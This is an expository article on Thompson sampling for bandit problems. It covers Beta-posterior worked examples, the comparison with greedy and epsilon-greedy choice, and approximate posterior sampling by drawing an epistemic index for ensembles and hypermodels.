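# Thompson sampling by drawing a model index and acting greedily under the sampled model

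## The bandit problem, greedy choice and Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a method for making a long series of decisions when the payoffs of the options are uncertain. Before each decision, it randomly draws one model of the payoffs that is plausible given the data so far, then takes the action that would be best if that model were true. Its inventor had clinical trials in mind, and websites use it to choose advertisements and news articles. In both settings, the decision-maker learns about an option only by choosing it, so each choice yields both an immediate payoff and data for later choices. The option with the highest immediate payoff is often not the most informative one, and statisticians call this tension the trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

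### The bandit problem

The standard setting for studying this trade-off is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a machine with several arms. Each arm pays out at random around its own average, which the gambler does not know. After pulling one arm, the gambler does not learn what the others would have paid. In the simplest version, each pull ends in success (a reward of 1) or failure (a reward of 0), and arm k succeeds with a fixed probability θₖ, its success rate. The gambler wants as many successes as possible over T pulls, where T is the horizon. For a website, the arms might be banner advertisements and a success might be a click.

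Researchers usually score a method by its regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. If θ* is the highest success rate and Nₖ(T) is the number of times the gambler pulls arm k in T decisions, then

regret(T) = Σₖ (θ* − θₖ) · E[Nₖ(T)].

The formula compares success rates, so pulling a bad arm adds to the regret even if the pull happens to win. If a method keeps giving a bad arm a fixed share of the pulls, its regret grows in proportion to T. A method that learns loses less and less per decision. This regret is defined for one particular set of success rates, and averaging it over all the sets the gambler considers possible gives the Bayesian regret.

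That average needs a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown success rates that describes the gambler's beliefs before seeing any data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution after the data. Suppose the prior for an arm's success rate is uniform between 0 and 1. After s successes and f failures, the posterior density at a rate θ is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ, so the posterior is the distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1). A Beta(α, β) distribution has mean α/(α + β) and becomes narrower as α + β grows. Each success adds one to α, each failure adds one to β, and arms the gambler did not pull keep their parameters.

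### Greedy choice and random exploration

A greedy gambler uses the posterior mean to estimate each arm's success rate and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. Only the arm being pulled produces new data, so a low estimate goes uncorrected if the gambler has stopped pulling that arm or never tried it.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, compared greedy choice with Thompson sampling on three arms whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They ran each method 10,000 times, for 1,000 decisions a run, starting from uniform priors. If greedy choice begins with the worst arm and succeeds twice, its estimate for that arm rises to 0.75, while the estimates for the other two stay at the prior mean of 0.5. More pulls move the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so greedy choice never tries the better arms.

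If ties go to the arm already in use, greedy choice leaves its first arm only when that arm's failures outnumber its successes. By a standard result on random walks, the probability that this never happens is 1 − (1 − p)/p for an arm with success rate p above one half, which is 0.75 for the 0.8 arm and about 0.57 for the 0.7 arm. The first arm is equally likely to be any of the three, so in about 44% of runs greedy choice starts with an inferior arm and never leaves it. In those runs, regret rises by 0.1 or 0.2 with every decision. In the same simulations, Thompson sampling was choosing the best arm by the last decision in the vast majority of runs.

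A common fix is to force some exploration. Epsilon-greedy choice takes the greedy action most of the time, but with a small probability ε it picks an arm uniformly at random, so every arm is eventually tried. However, the random picks ignore what the data have already shown. An arm that is almost certainly inferior gets as many of them as one the gambler knows almost nothing about. If ninety-eight of a hundred arms have already been ruled out, 98% of the exploration is wasted. The waste also continues long after the gambler has identified the best arm. On the three arms above, with ε at 0.1, the gambler still loses an average of 0.01 successes per decision, or ten per thousand decisions.

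Lowering ε reduces the loss but slows learning. Scott (2010), in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, acknowledges that shrinking ε over time can perform well under a suitable schedule. But someone has to choose the schedule, and exploration still pulls promising and hopeless arms equally often.

### A worked example

Thompson sampling draws a random number from each arm's posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw, whereas greedy choice pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean. In an example from the November 2017 draft of the tutorial by Russo and colleagues, a gambler starts with a uniform prior for each of three arms. The gambler has tried arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 only five times, with two successes.

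| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes / trials | 600 / 1,000 | 400 / 1,000 | 2 / 5 |
| Posterior | Beta(601,401) | Beta(401,601) | Beta(3,4) |
| Posterior mean | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Chance that greedy choice picks it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance under epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Chance under Thompson sampling | 0.82 | about 0 | 0.18 |

Arms 2 and 3 have similar means, but the gambler knows far more about arm 2. Its success rate is almost certainly within a few hundredths of 0.40, so it has practically no chance of beating arm 1. The central 95% of arm 3's posterior runs from about 0.12 to 0.78, and a good part of that range lies above 0.60.

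Whether to try arm 3 depends on how many decisions remain. Pulling arm 3 instead of arm 1 loses 0.17 successes on average. But there is an 18% chance that arm 3 is the better arm, and if it is, its success rate averages about 0.69, a gain of 0.09 on every later decision. Knowing for certain which arm was better would therefore add about 0.017 successes per remaining decision. With ten decisions left, even perfect knowledge would not make up for the loss from one pull. With a thousand left, it would add about 17 successes, while ten trial pulls would lose fewer than two.

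The figure of 0.18 is approximately the probability that a draw from Beta(3,4) exceeds 0.6, since arm 1's posterior is so narrow that its draw can be treated as 0.6. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, repeatedly use the identity that a draw from Beta(a, b) exceeds y with the same probability that a + b − 1 independent trials, each with success rate y, produce at most a − 1 successes. Here, that is the probability of at most two successes in six trials with success rate 0.6. The probabilities of zero, one and two successes are 0.004, 0.037 and 0.138, which add up to 0.179. Accounting for the spread in arm 1's posterior changes only the third decimal. Arm 2 would need roughly a nine-standard-deviation event to win, so arm 1 has the remaining probability of 0.82.

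(Elsewhere the 2017 draft gives arm 3 the parameters (4,6). Those would yield about 0.10, so they cannot be the source of the 0.18. In the published version Russo and colleagues changed the data for arm 3 to one success in three trials, hence Beta(2,3), and by coincidence the identity again gives 0.179.)

These selection probabilities are also the posterior probabilities that each arm is the best one. The draws come from the posteriors, which describe the gambler's beliefs about the three true success rates. The chance that arm 3 has the highest draw therefore equals the chance, given the evidence so far, that arm 3 has the highest true rate. Scott calls the method randomized probability matching for this reason. He also points out that nobody has to compute the probabilities, because drawing all the unknown quantities once and picking the best arm under that draw selects each arm with the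 right probability.

The amount of exploration then changes with the results. If the gambler pulls arm 3 and it succeeds, its posterior becomes Beta(4,4) and its chance of selection at the next decision rises to 0.29. If it fails, the posterior becomes Beta(3,5) and the chance falls to 0.10. Ten more pulls of arm 3 with four successes, in line with its record so far, would lower the chance to about 0.06. The gambler has no ε to tune and loses almost no reward on arm 2.

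The random number that Thompson sampling draws for an arm is a plausible success rate, not a simulated outcome. Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two, which is a common mistake. A gambler who simulated one success or failure per arm, and broke ties at random, would pull arm 2 at about 27% of decisions in this example. More data would not help, because a single outcome stays random even when the success rate is known exactly. Draws of a success rate vary less as the posterior narrows, so Thompson sampling stops exploring once it is clear which arm is best.

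Scott describes Thompson sampling as a heuristic that is not known to optimise any particular objective. The statistician John Gittins found a rule that maximises expected reward when the arms are unrelated and future rewards lose value at a constant rate. The rule is to play the arm with the highest Gittins index, which is the discounted reward expected from playing that arm and then continuing optimally. But the index is hard to compute, and the rule can lead to playing an inferior arm for ever. The rule also loses its guarantee under other forms of discounting, and it can be far from optimal when the arms share features, as versions of a web page do.

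### From 1933 to the 2018 tutorial

William R. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for deciding which of two treatments to give patients in a trial. Researchers largely ignored it for more than seventy years, although several rediscovered it independently. Interest returned around 2010, when Scott, at Google, argued that modern computing made the method practical for almost any kind of reward. A year later, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li tested it at Yahoo on advertising and news recommendation. They found it highly competitive, called it "surprisingly unpopular", and suspected that the lack of theory was the reason. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved that the method's regret grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. In 2012, Kaufmann and colleagues showed that it attains the best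 possible long-run rate for success-or-failure rewards, a question that had been open since Thompson's paper. By July 2018, when Russo and colleagues published the final version of their tutorial, Adobe, Amazon, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Netflix and Twitter had all used some form of the method.

### The general algorithm

The method does not depend on having one success rate per arm, so it also applies to most of those companies' problems, which do not look like a row of unrelated slot machines. Let θ now stand for a whole model, meaning everything unknown that affects the outcomes of actions, and let p be the current distribution over models, which starts as the prior. Each decision has three steps.

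1. **Sample.** Draw one model θ̂ from p.
2. **Optimise.** Take the action x with the highest expected reward under θ̂, as if θ̂ were the truth.
3. **Update.** Observe the outcome y and replace p with the posterior. If there are finitely many candidate models, this means multiplying the probability of each by the probability that it gave to y, and rescaling so that the total is one.

Thompson sampling starts each decision by drawing a new θ from p. Greedy choice starts with the average of θ under p instead and is otherwise the same.

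An example from Russo and colleagues shows what the general form adds. A commuter wants to find the fastest of 184,756 routes to work, far too many to try one by one. The model consists of an average travel time for each stretch of road rather than for each route. Thompson sampling draws a plausible time for every stretch and finds the fastest route under those times with a standard shortest-path algorithm. The commuter takes that route, and the time she records on each stretch updates the posterior for that stretch. This improves the estimate for every other route that includes the stretch, so one drive informs the estimates for thousands of routes.

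Chapelle and Li extend Thompson sampling by letting the expected reward depend on a context, such as a description of the user visiting a page, so the best article under the same sampled model can differ between users. Agrawal and Goyal keep the Beta posteriors for rewards anywhere between 0 and 1 by randomly converting each reward to a success or a failure. A reward of 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7 and as a failure otherwise, which leaves each arm's average reward unchanged.

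In practice, the first step is the hard part. For success-or-failure arms, the posterior is a Beta distribution, and any statistics package can draw from it. When the model is a neural network with millions of parameters, no such formula exists, and neither the update nor the draw can be exact. One approach is to draw a random index from a fixed distribution and pass it through a trained function that turns the index into a model.

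## Drawing an index from a fixed distribution

This approach splits the random draw in Thompson sampling into a source of randomness that never changes and a function that changes with the data. Statistical software often works the same way. To draw from a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, a program can draw z from the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and return 100 + 15z. If new data move the mean to 104 and shrink the standard deviation to 9, the program still draws z from the standard bell curve but returns 104 + 9z.

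### The procedure

f_θ(a, z) is the average reward that the trained function predicts for action a when the index is z. θ is the function's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, while θ̂ still means a sampled model. Holding z fixed and letting a vary gives one complete model of the rewards. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) call z the epistemic index and its fixed distribution the reference distribution, P_Z. Typical choices for P_Z are a uniform distribution over a finite set and a standard Gaussian, which is the standard bell curve in each coordinate of z. Each decision has three steps.

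1. Draw an index z from P_Z.
2. Take the action a that maximises f_θ(a, z).
3. Observe the outcome and update θ.

Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hypermodels for Exploration*, implement Thompson sampling this way, using a function that maps z to the parameters of a reward model. The first two steps need only one random draw and one search for the best action. The third step is harder because the updated function must produce models that agree where data are plentiful but still differ where data are scarce.

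### Two meanings of "index"

The word "index" has an older meaning in work on Thompson sampling. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, label every candidate reward function with a parameter and call the set of labels an index set, and their version of Thompson sampling draws an index from the posterior. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, use the word in the same way, and Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, refer to a "model index". In all three papers, a given index always refers to the same model, and the data change the probability of drawing it. An epistemic index z is instead drawn from a fixed distribution, and the data change the model that each z refers to.

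Both kinds of index appear in *Ensemble Sampling*. Lu and Van Roy describe exact Thompson sampling as drawing a model index from the posterior. Their approximation stores M models and draws a number m uniformly from 1 to M. Each number always has probability 1/M, but the model stored under it changes with every observation, so m is an index in the newer sense. From here on, "index" means z. Neither kind of index is related to the Gittins index.

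### Why this can be exact Thompson sampling

Suppose there are K actions, and let r be the list of their true average rewards. Given the history H of past actions and outcomes, the posterior is a distribution over r. The function f_θ carries P_Z to the posterior if the list

(f_θ(a₁, z), …, f_θ(a_K, z)), with z drawn from P_Z,

has the same distribution as r given H. Let best(v) be the position of the largest entry in a list v, with a fixed rule for ties. Then, for every action a,

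P(procedure takes a | H) = P(best(f_θ(·, z)) = a | H) = P(best(r) = a | H).

The second equality holds because applying the same rule to two lists with the same distribution gives results with the same distribution. The last expression is the posterior probability that a is the best action, which is also the probability that Thompson sampling takes a. If the update restores the match after every observation, and each decision uses a fresh z, the two methods produce the same distribution over whole sequences of actions and rewards. Their expected regret is then the same on every problem.

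The match must hold for all the actions jointly, because matching each action's distribution separately is a weaker condition. The ten-arm example below shows what can go wrong when only the weaker condition holds. Osband and colleagues similarly define their networks as equivalent to Bayesian neural networks (networks with a probability distribution over their weights) when the outputs of both at any set of inputs have the same joint distribution.

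Fixing the reference distribution in advance loses no generality in principle. Dwaracherla and colleagues use a theorem of Brenier to show that, for finitely many actions with bounded average rewards, any distribution over reward functions can be produced by applying some function to a standard Gaussian with one coordinate per action. The theorem doesn't give a practical way to compute that function or update it after a new observation, but both can be done exactly for a few simple models.

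### A Gaussian linear model

Suppose each action a is a list of features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown coefficients. If the prior on the coefficients and the noise in the rewards are both Gaussian, the posterior is Gaussian too, with a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. To sample a model, draw z from a standard Gaussian with one coordinate per coefficient and set

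θ̂ = μ + Lz, where LL′ = Σ.

A standard routine, the Cholesky decomposition, finds a suitable L. The draw is exact because a linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, and μ + Lz has mean μ and covariance LL′ = Σ. The procedure then takes the action with the highest value of a·θ̂. After a reward y from action a, with noise variance σ², the updates are

Σ_new = (Σ⁻¹ + aa′/σ²)⁻¹ and μ_new = Σ_new(Σ⁻¹μ + ay/σ²).

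The adjustable parameters here are μ and L. The data change both, and z keeps its standard Gaussian distribution.

Suppose a website can show a headline, a picture or both, and the reward for showing both is the sum of two unknown contributions. Each contribution has a standard Gaussian prior, and the noise variance is 1. Before any data, μ is zero and L is the identity matrix, so the index z = (1, 0) gives contributions of 1 for the headline and 0 for the picture. The site then shows both and receives a reward of 3. The posterior mean of each contribution rises to 1, each variance falls to 2/3, and the covariance between them becomes −1/3. The covariance is negative because the site saw only the total, so if the headline contributed more, the picture must have contributed less. The new L has rows (0.816, 0) and (−0.408, 0.707), and the same index now gives contributions of about 1.82 and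 0.59.

The two coordinates of z are still independent, but the sampled contributions are not, because the first coordinate now affects both. The variance of the sampled total has fallen from 2 to 2/3, while the variance of the difference between the contributions is still 2, since seeing the total gave no information about the difference.

### The three arms again

The arms in the previous section's worked example have Beta posteriors, which a linear function of a Gaussian cannot reproduce. Applying each arm's quantile function to a uniform random number does reproduce them. The quantile function maps a number u between 0 and 1 to the success rate that has posterior probability u below it, so if u is uniform, the result has exactly the arm's posterior distribution. Because the three posteriors are independent, the index needs three independent uniform numbers, z = (z₁, z₂, z₃), and the sampled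 success rate of arm i is its quantile function evaluated at zᵢ. Dwaracherla and colleagues similarly give each arm its own block of the index in a simulation with independent Gaussian arms.

With z = (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), the sampled success rates are the medians of the first two posteriors, 0.60 and 0.40, and the 90th percentile of the third, about 0.667, so the gambler pulls arm 3. If z₃ is 0.5, arm 3's sampled rate is about 0.42, and the gambler pulls arm 1. If arm 1's rate is taken as 0.6, arm 3 wins whenever z₃ is above 0.821, which gives it the same 18% chance as before.

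One more pull of arm 3 changes its quantile function, and with it the success rate that each value of z₃ produces.

| Arm 3's posterior | Rate at z₃ = 0.5 | Rate at z₃ = 0.9 | z₃ needed to beat 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now: Beta(3,4) | 0.42 | 0.667 | 0.821 |
| After a success: Beta(4,4) | 0.50 | 0.721 | 0.710 |
| After a failure: Beta(3,5) | 0.36 | 0.596 | 0.904 |

After a failure, the gambler chooses arm 1 with the same index that had previously selected arm 3, by a margin of less than 0.01. The gambler explores less because fewer values of z₃ now result in choosing arm 3.

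### One draw for all actions

In step 2, the procedure compares all the actions under the same z. This makes no practical difference for the three arms, because each arm uses its own coordinate of z and the coordinates are independent. Using the same z matters when learning about one action changes beliefs about another.

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and ten other arms share one unknown average reward, whose posterior is uniform between 0 and 1. Since only one number is unknown, the index can be a single number z drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with f_θ(a, z) = z for each of the ten arms. The draw exceeds 0.5 with probability one half, so the gambler pulls one of the ten arms half the time. This is correct because the posterior probability that the ten arms are better than the certain one is also one half.

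Now suppose the gambler draws a number independently for each of the ten arms. Each number has the right distribution on its own, but the gambler pulls the certain arm only if all ten fall below 0.5, which happens with probability 1/1,024. The gambler therefore pulls one of the ten arms 99.9% of the time. This amounts to sampling models in which the ten arms have different averages, although the posterior gives such models zero probability.

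This mistake doesn't lower the expected reward of the first decision, because every arm has an expected reward of 0.5, but it does lower the expected reward later. Once the data have reduced the probability that the shared average exceeds 0.5 to 10%, a shared draw selects one of the ten arms 10% of the time, while separate draws do so 65% of the time. When that probability falls to 1%, separate draws still select one of them 9.6% of the time. The excess would be larger with more arms in the group.

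Separate draws are correct when the posteriors are independent. *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024) proves this for a planner that searches a tree of possible future moves. If the values at the branch ends are independent under the posterior, drawing each value separately selects each branch end with the right probability. The paper adds that one can easily imagine problems where this assumption fails, because a reward in one state can be informative about other actions or states.

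Separate draws are attractive because they need less memory and computation. As *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) points out, a joint Gaussian posterior over K actions, each with d parameters, needs a covariance matrix with K²d² entries, and the time per update grows as K³d³. With a thousand actions and ten parameters each, that is 100 million entries and about a trillion operations per update. Separate priors for each action avoid this, but the system then has to learn about every action from scratch.

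Another way to save computation is to keep the joint model but ignore its correlations when sampling. *On Thompson Sampling and Bilateral Uncertainty in Additive Bayesian Optimization* (2025) considers this for an unknown function that is a sum of simpler ones. "Marginal Thompson sampling" draws each component separately, so the draws can run in parallel. In the website example, it would draw the headline's and the picture's contributions separately, each with the correct variance of 2/3. The sampled total would then have variance 4/3, twice the correct value, and the difference would have variance 4/3 instead of 2. The site would therefore explore with too much uncertainty about the total and too little about which part contributes more.

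Russo and colleagues simulated the effect of ignoring correlations, using the commuter from the previous section. In this version, events such as bad weather slow many roads on the same day. A slow trip might mean that all the roads on the route are usually slow, or that the day was unusual and all of them are faster than they seemed, so the posterior travel times for those roads are correlated. The commuter lost substantially less time when the model included these correlations than when it treated each road separately. The simpler model also updated incorrectly on the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the draw.

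Draws can also be too strongly correlated. *Thompson Sampling for the MNL-Bandit* (2017) is about choosing which products to offer customers. To make the method easier to analyse, the paper approximates each product's posterior by a Gaussian and builds the draws for all products from one standard Gaussian number. The probability that all K products in the best selection look promising at once is then constant, whereas under independent draws it shrinks exponentially with K. But the highest draw also varies much less, which reduces exploration. The ten arms show this loss of exploration. If their averages were drawn independently, at least one would exceed 0.5 with probability 99.9%, but a single shared number would lead the gambler to one of them only half the time.

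The size of this effect depends on the correlation between the arms' draws. *Structure, Not Belief* (Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala, 2026) studies problems in which the learner plays several arms per round. It keeps each arm's posterior mean and standard deviation fixed and changes only the correlations between the draws. For two arms with standard deviation s and correlation ρ, the difference between the draws has variance 2s²(1 − ρ). If all arms have the same standard deviation and every pair has correlation ρ, the arms are chosen with the same probabilities as under independent draws with the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.7, the multiplier is about 0.55.

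Kakaria and colleagues first asked a language model to group similar arms, then gave arms in the same group the strongest correlation. On simulated problems with 2,500 rounds, this reduced regret by 19% compared with independent draws. A further simulation without the language model suggests that the gain on these problems came mostly from exploring less, not from information in the groups. Random groups reduced regret by 13.8%, and groups sorted by the arms' true quality reduced it by 13.9%. Keeping the draws independent and multiplying every standard deviation by 0.6 reduced it by 27.1%. By 25,000 rounds, the advantage had shrunk to about 3% for the correlated draws and about 1% for the narrower independent draws. Lower regret over a few thousand decisions is therefore weak evidence that a method draws from the right joint posterior.

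### How long to keep an index

In a bandit problem, an action doesn't change the situation the agent faces next, and the procedure draws a new index for each decision. Other problems, such as games, come in episodes in which each action does affect the next situation. The agent can then draw a new index at every step or keep one for the whole episode.

Russo and colleagues compare the two on a chain of 2N + 1 positions. The agent starts each episode in the middle, with just enough steps to reach either end. The only reward is at one end, and each end is equally likely to have it. The agent knows how its moves work but not which end has the reward.

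Suppose the agent draws one index per episode. The sampled model places the reward at one end, say the right, so the best plan under that model is to walk right for N steps. On arrival the agent either finds the reward or learns that it must be at the other end. From the second episode on, it collects the reward in every episode.

If the agent draws a new index at every step, it also redraws which end it treats as rewarding. It has no data favouring either end, so each step is equally likely to go left or right. Reaching the rewarding end takes N steps in the same direction, which has probability 1/2ᴺ, so finding the first reward by chance takes about 2ᴺ episodes. Reaching the empty end would also reveal where the reward is, which halves the expected wait for that information. With N = 20, that is still more than 500,000 episodes, compared with one if the agent keeps the same index for the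 whole episode.

Each step in that failure is a correct draw from the posterior, but together the steps do not form a plan that is best under any one model. Russo and colleagues deal with this by treating a whole policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, as one action in a bandit problem whose rounds are episodes. The equivalence argument above then applies unchanged, so an index drawn once per episode selects each policy with the posterior probability that it is the best. The commuter already works this way because she plans her entire route under one set of sampled travel times.

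The chain is an extreme case, because the agent's prior leaves nothing to learn except at the two ends. Russo and colleagues also ran it with a vaguer prior, under which the agent did not know what its moves would do and any position might give a reward. Drawing at every step then did less badly, but still worse than drawing once per episode, and the gap grew with the length of the chain. Drawing once per episode also takes less computation, since the agent has to find the best policy only once per episode.

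*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same rule to a neural network that predicts the long-run value of each action. The agent draws z at the start of an episode and takes the action with the highest predicted value under that z at each step until the episode ends. Training continues during the episode, so the predictions for the fixed z can change.

*Successor Uncertainties* (2018) also proposes matching the posterior distribution over policies as the aim of exploration in such problems. Many earlier methods focused on passing uncertainty about later rewards back to the steps that lead to them. The paper shows that, when rewards are sparse, this is neither sufficient nor necessary for exploring as Thompson sampling would. Matching Thompson sampling depends on how often the agent follows each policy, and quite different distributions over values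 can give the same frequencies. For example, adding the same random number to every policy's value changes all the values but not which policy is best.

An index can also be kept for too long. If the gambler with three arms drew z = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) once and never replaced it, they would always choose the arm with the highest posterior median. This is almost the same as greedy choice and can likewise get stuck on an inferior arm. The equivalence argument does not cover this case because it requires an index that is independent of the history, and a reused index has already influenced that history through earlier choices.

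## How ensembles, hypermodels and epinets turn an index into a model

### Why exact posteriors are out of reach

Bayes' rule applies to a neural network just as it does to a success rate. The posterior density of a list of weights is proportional to its prior density times the probability of the data under those weights, and a computer can calculate this product for any one list. Drawing from the posterior is much harder because it depends on how the product compares across all possible lists. A mean and a covariance matrix are enough to describe the posterior in the Gaussian linear model, but a network's posterior has no such summary because its predictions are not linear in its weights.

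The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centered at the weights with the highest posterior density, and sets the covariance from the curvature of the log density there. A draw is then the mean plus a matrix times z, as in the linear model. Lu and Van Roy point out that this suits only posteriors with a single peak, and that the computing time grows with the square of the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, the covariance matrix would have a trillion entries.

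Langevin sampling uses no formula for the posterior. It moves one list of weights around at random, with a pull towards higher density:

θ ← θ + ε∇log p(θ | data) + √(2ε)·w, with w a fresh standard Gaussian vector.

After enough small steps, θ is approximately a draw from the posterior. But an exact gradient uses every past observation, and the sampler needs many steps before θ no longer depends on its starting value. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, note that the computation one such method needs per decision grows in proportion to the length of the history.

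Ensembles, hypermodels and epinets avoid a new search through the weights at each decision, because they adjust the trained function only slightly after each observation.

### Ensembles

In an ensemble, the index m selects one of M stored models, so the hard part is keeping those models as spread out as the posterior.

Lu and Van Roy give an update that does this for the Gaussian linear model. Each member starts as its own draw θ̂ₘ from the prior. After action a yields a reward y, the algorithm draws separate Gaussian noise wₘ for each member, with the same variance σ² as the noise in the rewards, and sets

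θ̂ₘ,new = Σ_new(Σ⁻¹θ̂ₘ + a(y + wₘ)/σ²).

This is the earlier update for the posterior mean, with y + wₘ in place of y. After any number of observations, member m equals the list of coefficients θ that minimises

∑ₛ (yₛ + wₛ,ₘ − aₛ·θ)²/σ² + (θ − θ̂₀,ₘ)′Σ₀⁻¹(θ − θ̂₀,ₘ),

where s runs over past decisions, θ̂₀,ₘ is the member's original prior draw and Σ₀ is the prior covariance. Each member therefore fits its own noisy copy of the rewards, and the second term pulls it towards its own prior draw.

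A single arm shows why this gives the right spread. Suppose the arm's average reward has a standard Gaussian prior and the reward noise has variance 1. After n rewards, the posterior mean is the sum of the rewards divided by n + 1, and the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1). Member m equals

(θ̂₀,ₘ + ∑ₛ (yₛ + wₛ,ₘ))/(n + 1).

Given the rewards, the only random parts are the prior draw and the n noise terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The member's mean is therefore the posterior mean, and its variance is (n + 1)/(n + 1)², which is 1/(n + 1). Both sources of randomness are necessary. Without the added noise, the variance after nine rewards would be 0.01 instead of 0.1, and without the prior draws, all members would start identical.

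The same update gives the right correlations. In the earlier website example, showing a headline and a picture together earned a reward of 3. Suppose one member's prior draw is 0.5 for the headline and −0.2 for the picture, and its noise is 0.4. It fits a reward of 3.4, which moves the two contributions to about 1.53 and 0.83. Their total rises from 0.3 to 2.37, but their difference stays at 0.7. The update leaves this difference unchanged in every member, so its variance across members stays at the prior value of 2, as in the exact posterior.

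Lu and Van Roy prove that, for any sequence of actions fixed in advance, the ensemble members are independent draws from the posterior given the rewards.

### When the members influence the actions

In a bandit problem, the algorithm chooses actions using the same members it later updates, so the actions are not fixed in advance. The history then carries information about the members' random draws, and the proof no longer applies.

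Suppose a gambler can pull the arm above or a second arm that always pays 0, and uses an ensemble with one member. If the member's prior draw is negative, the gambler pulls the second arm. That produces no data about the uncertain arm, so the member never changes and the gambler never tries the uncertain arm. This happens half the time, and in half of those cases the uncertain arm is better, so regret grows in proportion to the horizon in a quarter of all runs. Exact Thompson sampling would draw again at the next decision and soon try the uncertain arm. With ten members, the chance that all the prior draws are negative is about 0.1%.

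The members are also biased when the gambler does pull the arm. With one member, a pull at the first decision means that its prior draw was positive, and positive draws average 0.80 instead of 0. After a reward y, the member is therefore centred on (y + 0.80)/2, which is 0.40 above the posterior mean of y/2. Its variance is also too small, at 0.34 instead of 0.5. In an ensemble of M members, the pull means only that the member drawn for that decision was positive, so the average bias per member falls to 0.40/M.

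Redrawing all the noise and refitting a model from scratch before every decision would remove this dependence. But refitting takes longer as the history grows, so updates would no longer be fast. Exact Thompson sampling in effect uses T independent models, one per decision, while an ensemble reuses the same M models, so its performance depends on how large M is.

For a neural network, Lu and Van Roy keep the same objective but replace the linear prediction aₛ·θ with the network's output. No formula gives the minimum, so each member takes a few steps of gradient descent after each decision. Their simulations used three steps, each on a batch of 64 observations. The noise attached to an observation stays the same, so a member can continue from its current weights. These members are no longer exact posterior draws, even with actions fixed in advance.

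### Resampled data and prior functions

Adding Gaussian noise to a reward makes less sense when the reward is a click or no click. A variant based on the bootstrap, a statistical method that resamples the data, gives the members different data sets instead. When an observation arrives, each member draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 and counts the observation that many times. The number is 0 with probability 0.37, 1 with probability 0.37, 2 with probability 0.18 and larger with probability 0.08. This imitates drawing t observations with replacement from a history of length t, because the number of copies of any one observation then has nearly the same distribution. The Poisson version avoids resampling the history when new observations arrive.

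Resampling can only repeat outcomes that have already occurred. If an arm has succeeded in both of its trials, every resampled record contains only successes, so the ensemble members agree too soon. For an arm without data, resampling produces no disagreement. Each member therefore also needs its own random draw from the prior.

In a neural network, the starting weights could in principle serve as that draw. But programmers usually start training from small weights, which give outputs near zero, so untrained members agree almost everywhere. Larger starting weights would make them differ, but gradient descent then tends to be too slow. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead make each member the sum of a trained network and a second network, called the prior function, whose random weights never change. They credit this method to a 2018 paper by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer.

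Suppose two members have prior functions that give 0.8 and −0.5 for an action whose average reward, after many trials, is 0.6. The first member's trained network learns a correction of −0.2 and the second's learns 1.1, so both members predict 0.6. For a very different action that nobody has tried, the prior functions might give −0.3 and 0.9. If the trained networks' outputs are still near zero there, the members' predictions stay close to those values and disagree.

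The result depends on how the trained networks generalise, because a correction learned for one action can carry over to another. It also depends on the size of the prior functions, which the designer chooses. In simulations by Dwaracherla and colleagues, prior functions that were much too small led to far too little exploration.

### Hypermodels

A hypermodel is a function g that maps an index to the weights of an ordinary network, called the base model. An ensemble fits this definition if z is a list of M numbers with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, since multiplying a matrix of stored models by z picks out one column. Dwaracherla and colleagues also use a linear hypermodel,

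θ̂ = g(z) = μ + Bz, with z from a standard Gaussian,

where θ̂ is the sampled list of weights, μ is a list of the same length and B is a matrix with one column per coordinate of z. For a linear base model, this is the earlier formula μ + Lz. For a neural network, gradient descent has to find μ and B.

The training loss extends the ensemble's objective to a continuous index. Let q(a, θ̂) be the reward that the base model predicts for action a with weights θ̂. When observation s arrives, the algorithm attaches to it a random vector cₛ of length 1, with as many coordinates as z. Training then minimises the average over z of

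∑ₛ (yₛ + σcₛ·z − q(aₛ, g(z)))²/(2σ²) + ‖g(z) − g₀(z)‖²/(2σₚ²),

where g₀ is the hypermodel before training and σₚ² acts as a prior variance. The second term pulls the model for each z towards its own starting point. In the first term, σcₛ·z is the added noise. For a fixed cₛ, it has variance σ² as z varies, and each z has its own noise for every observation. Each gradient step uses a random batch of observations and a random batch of indices.

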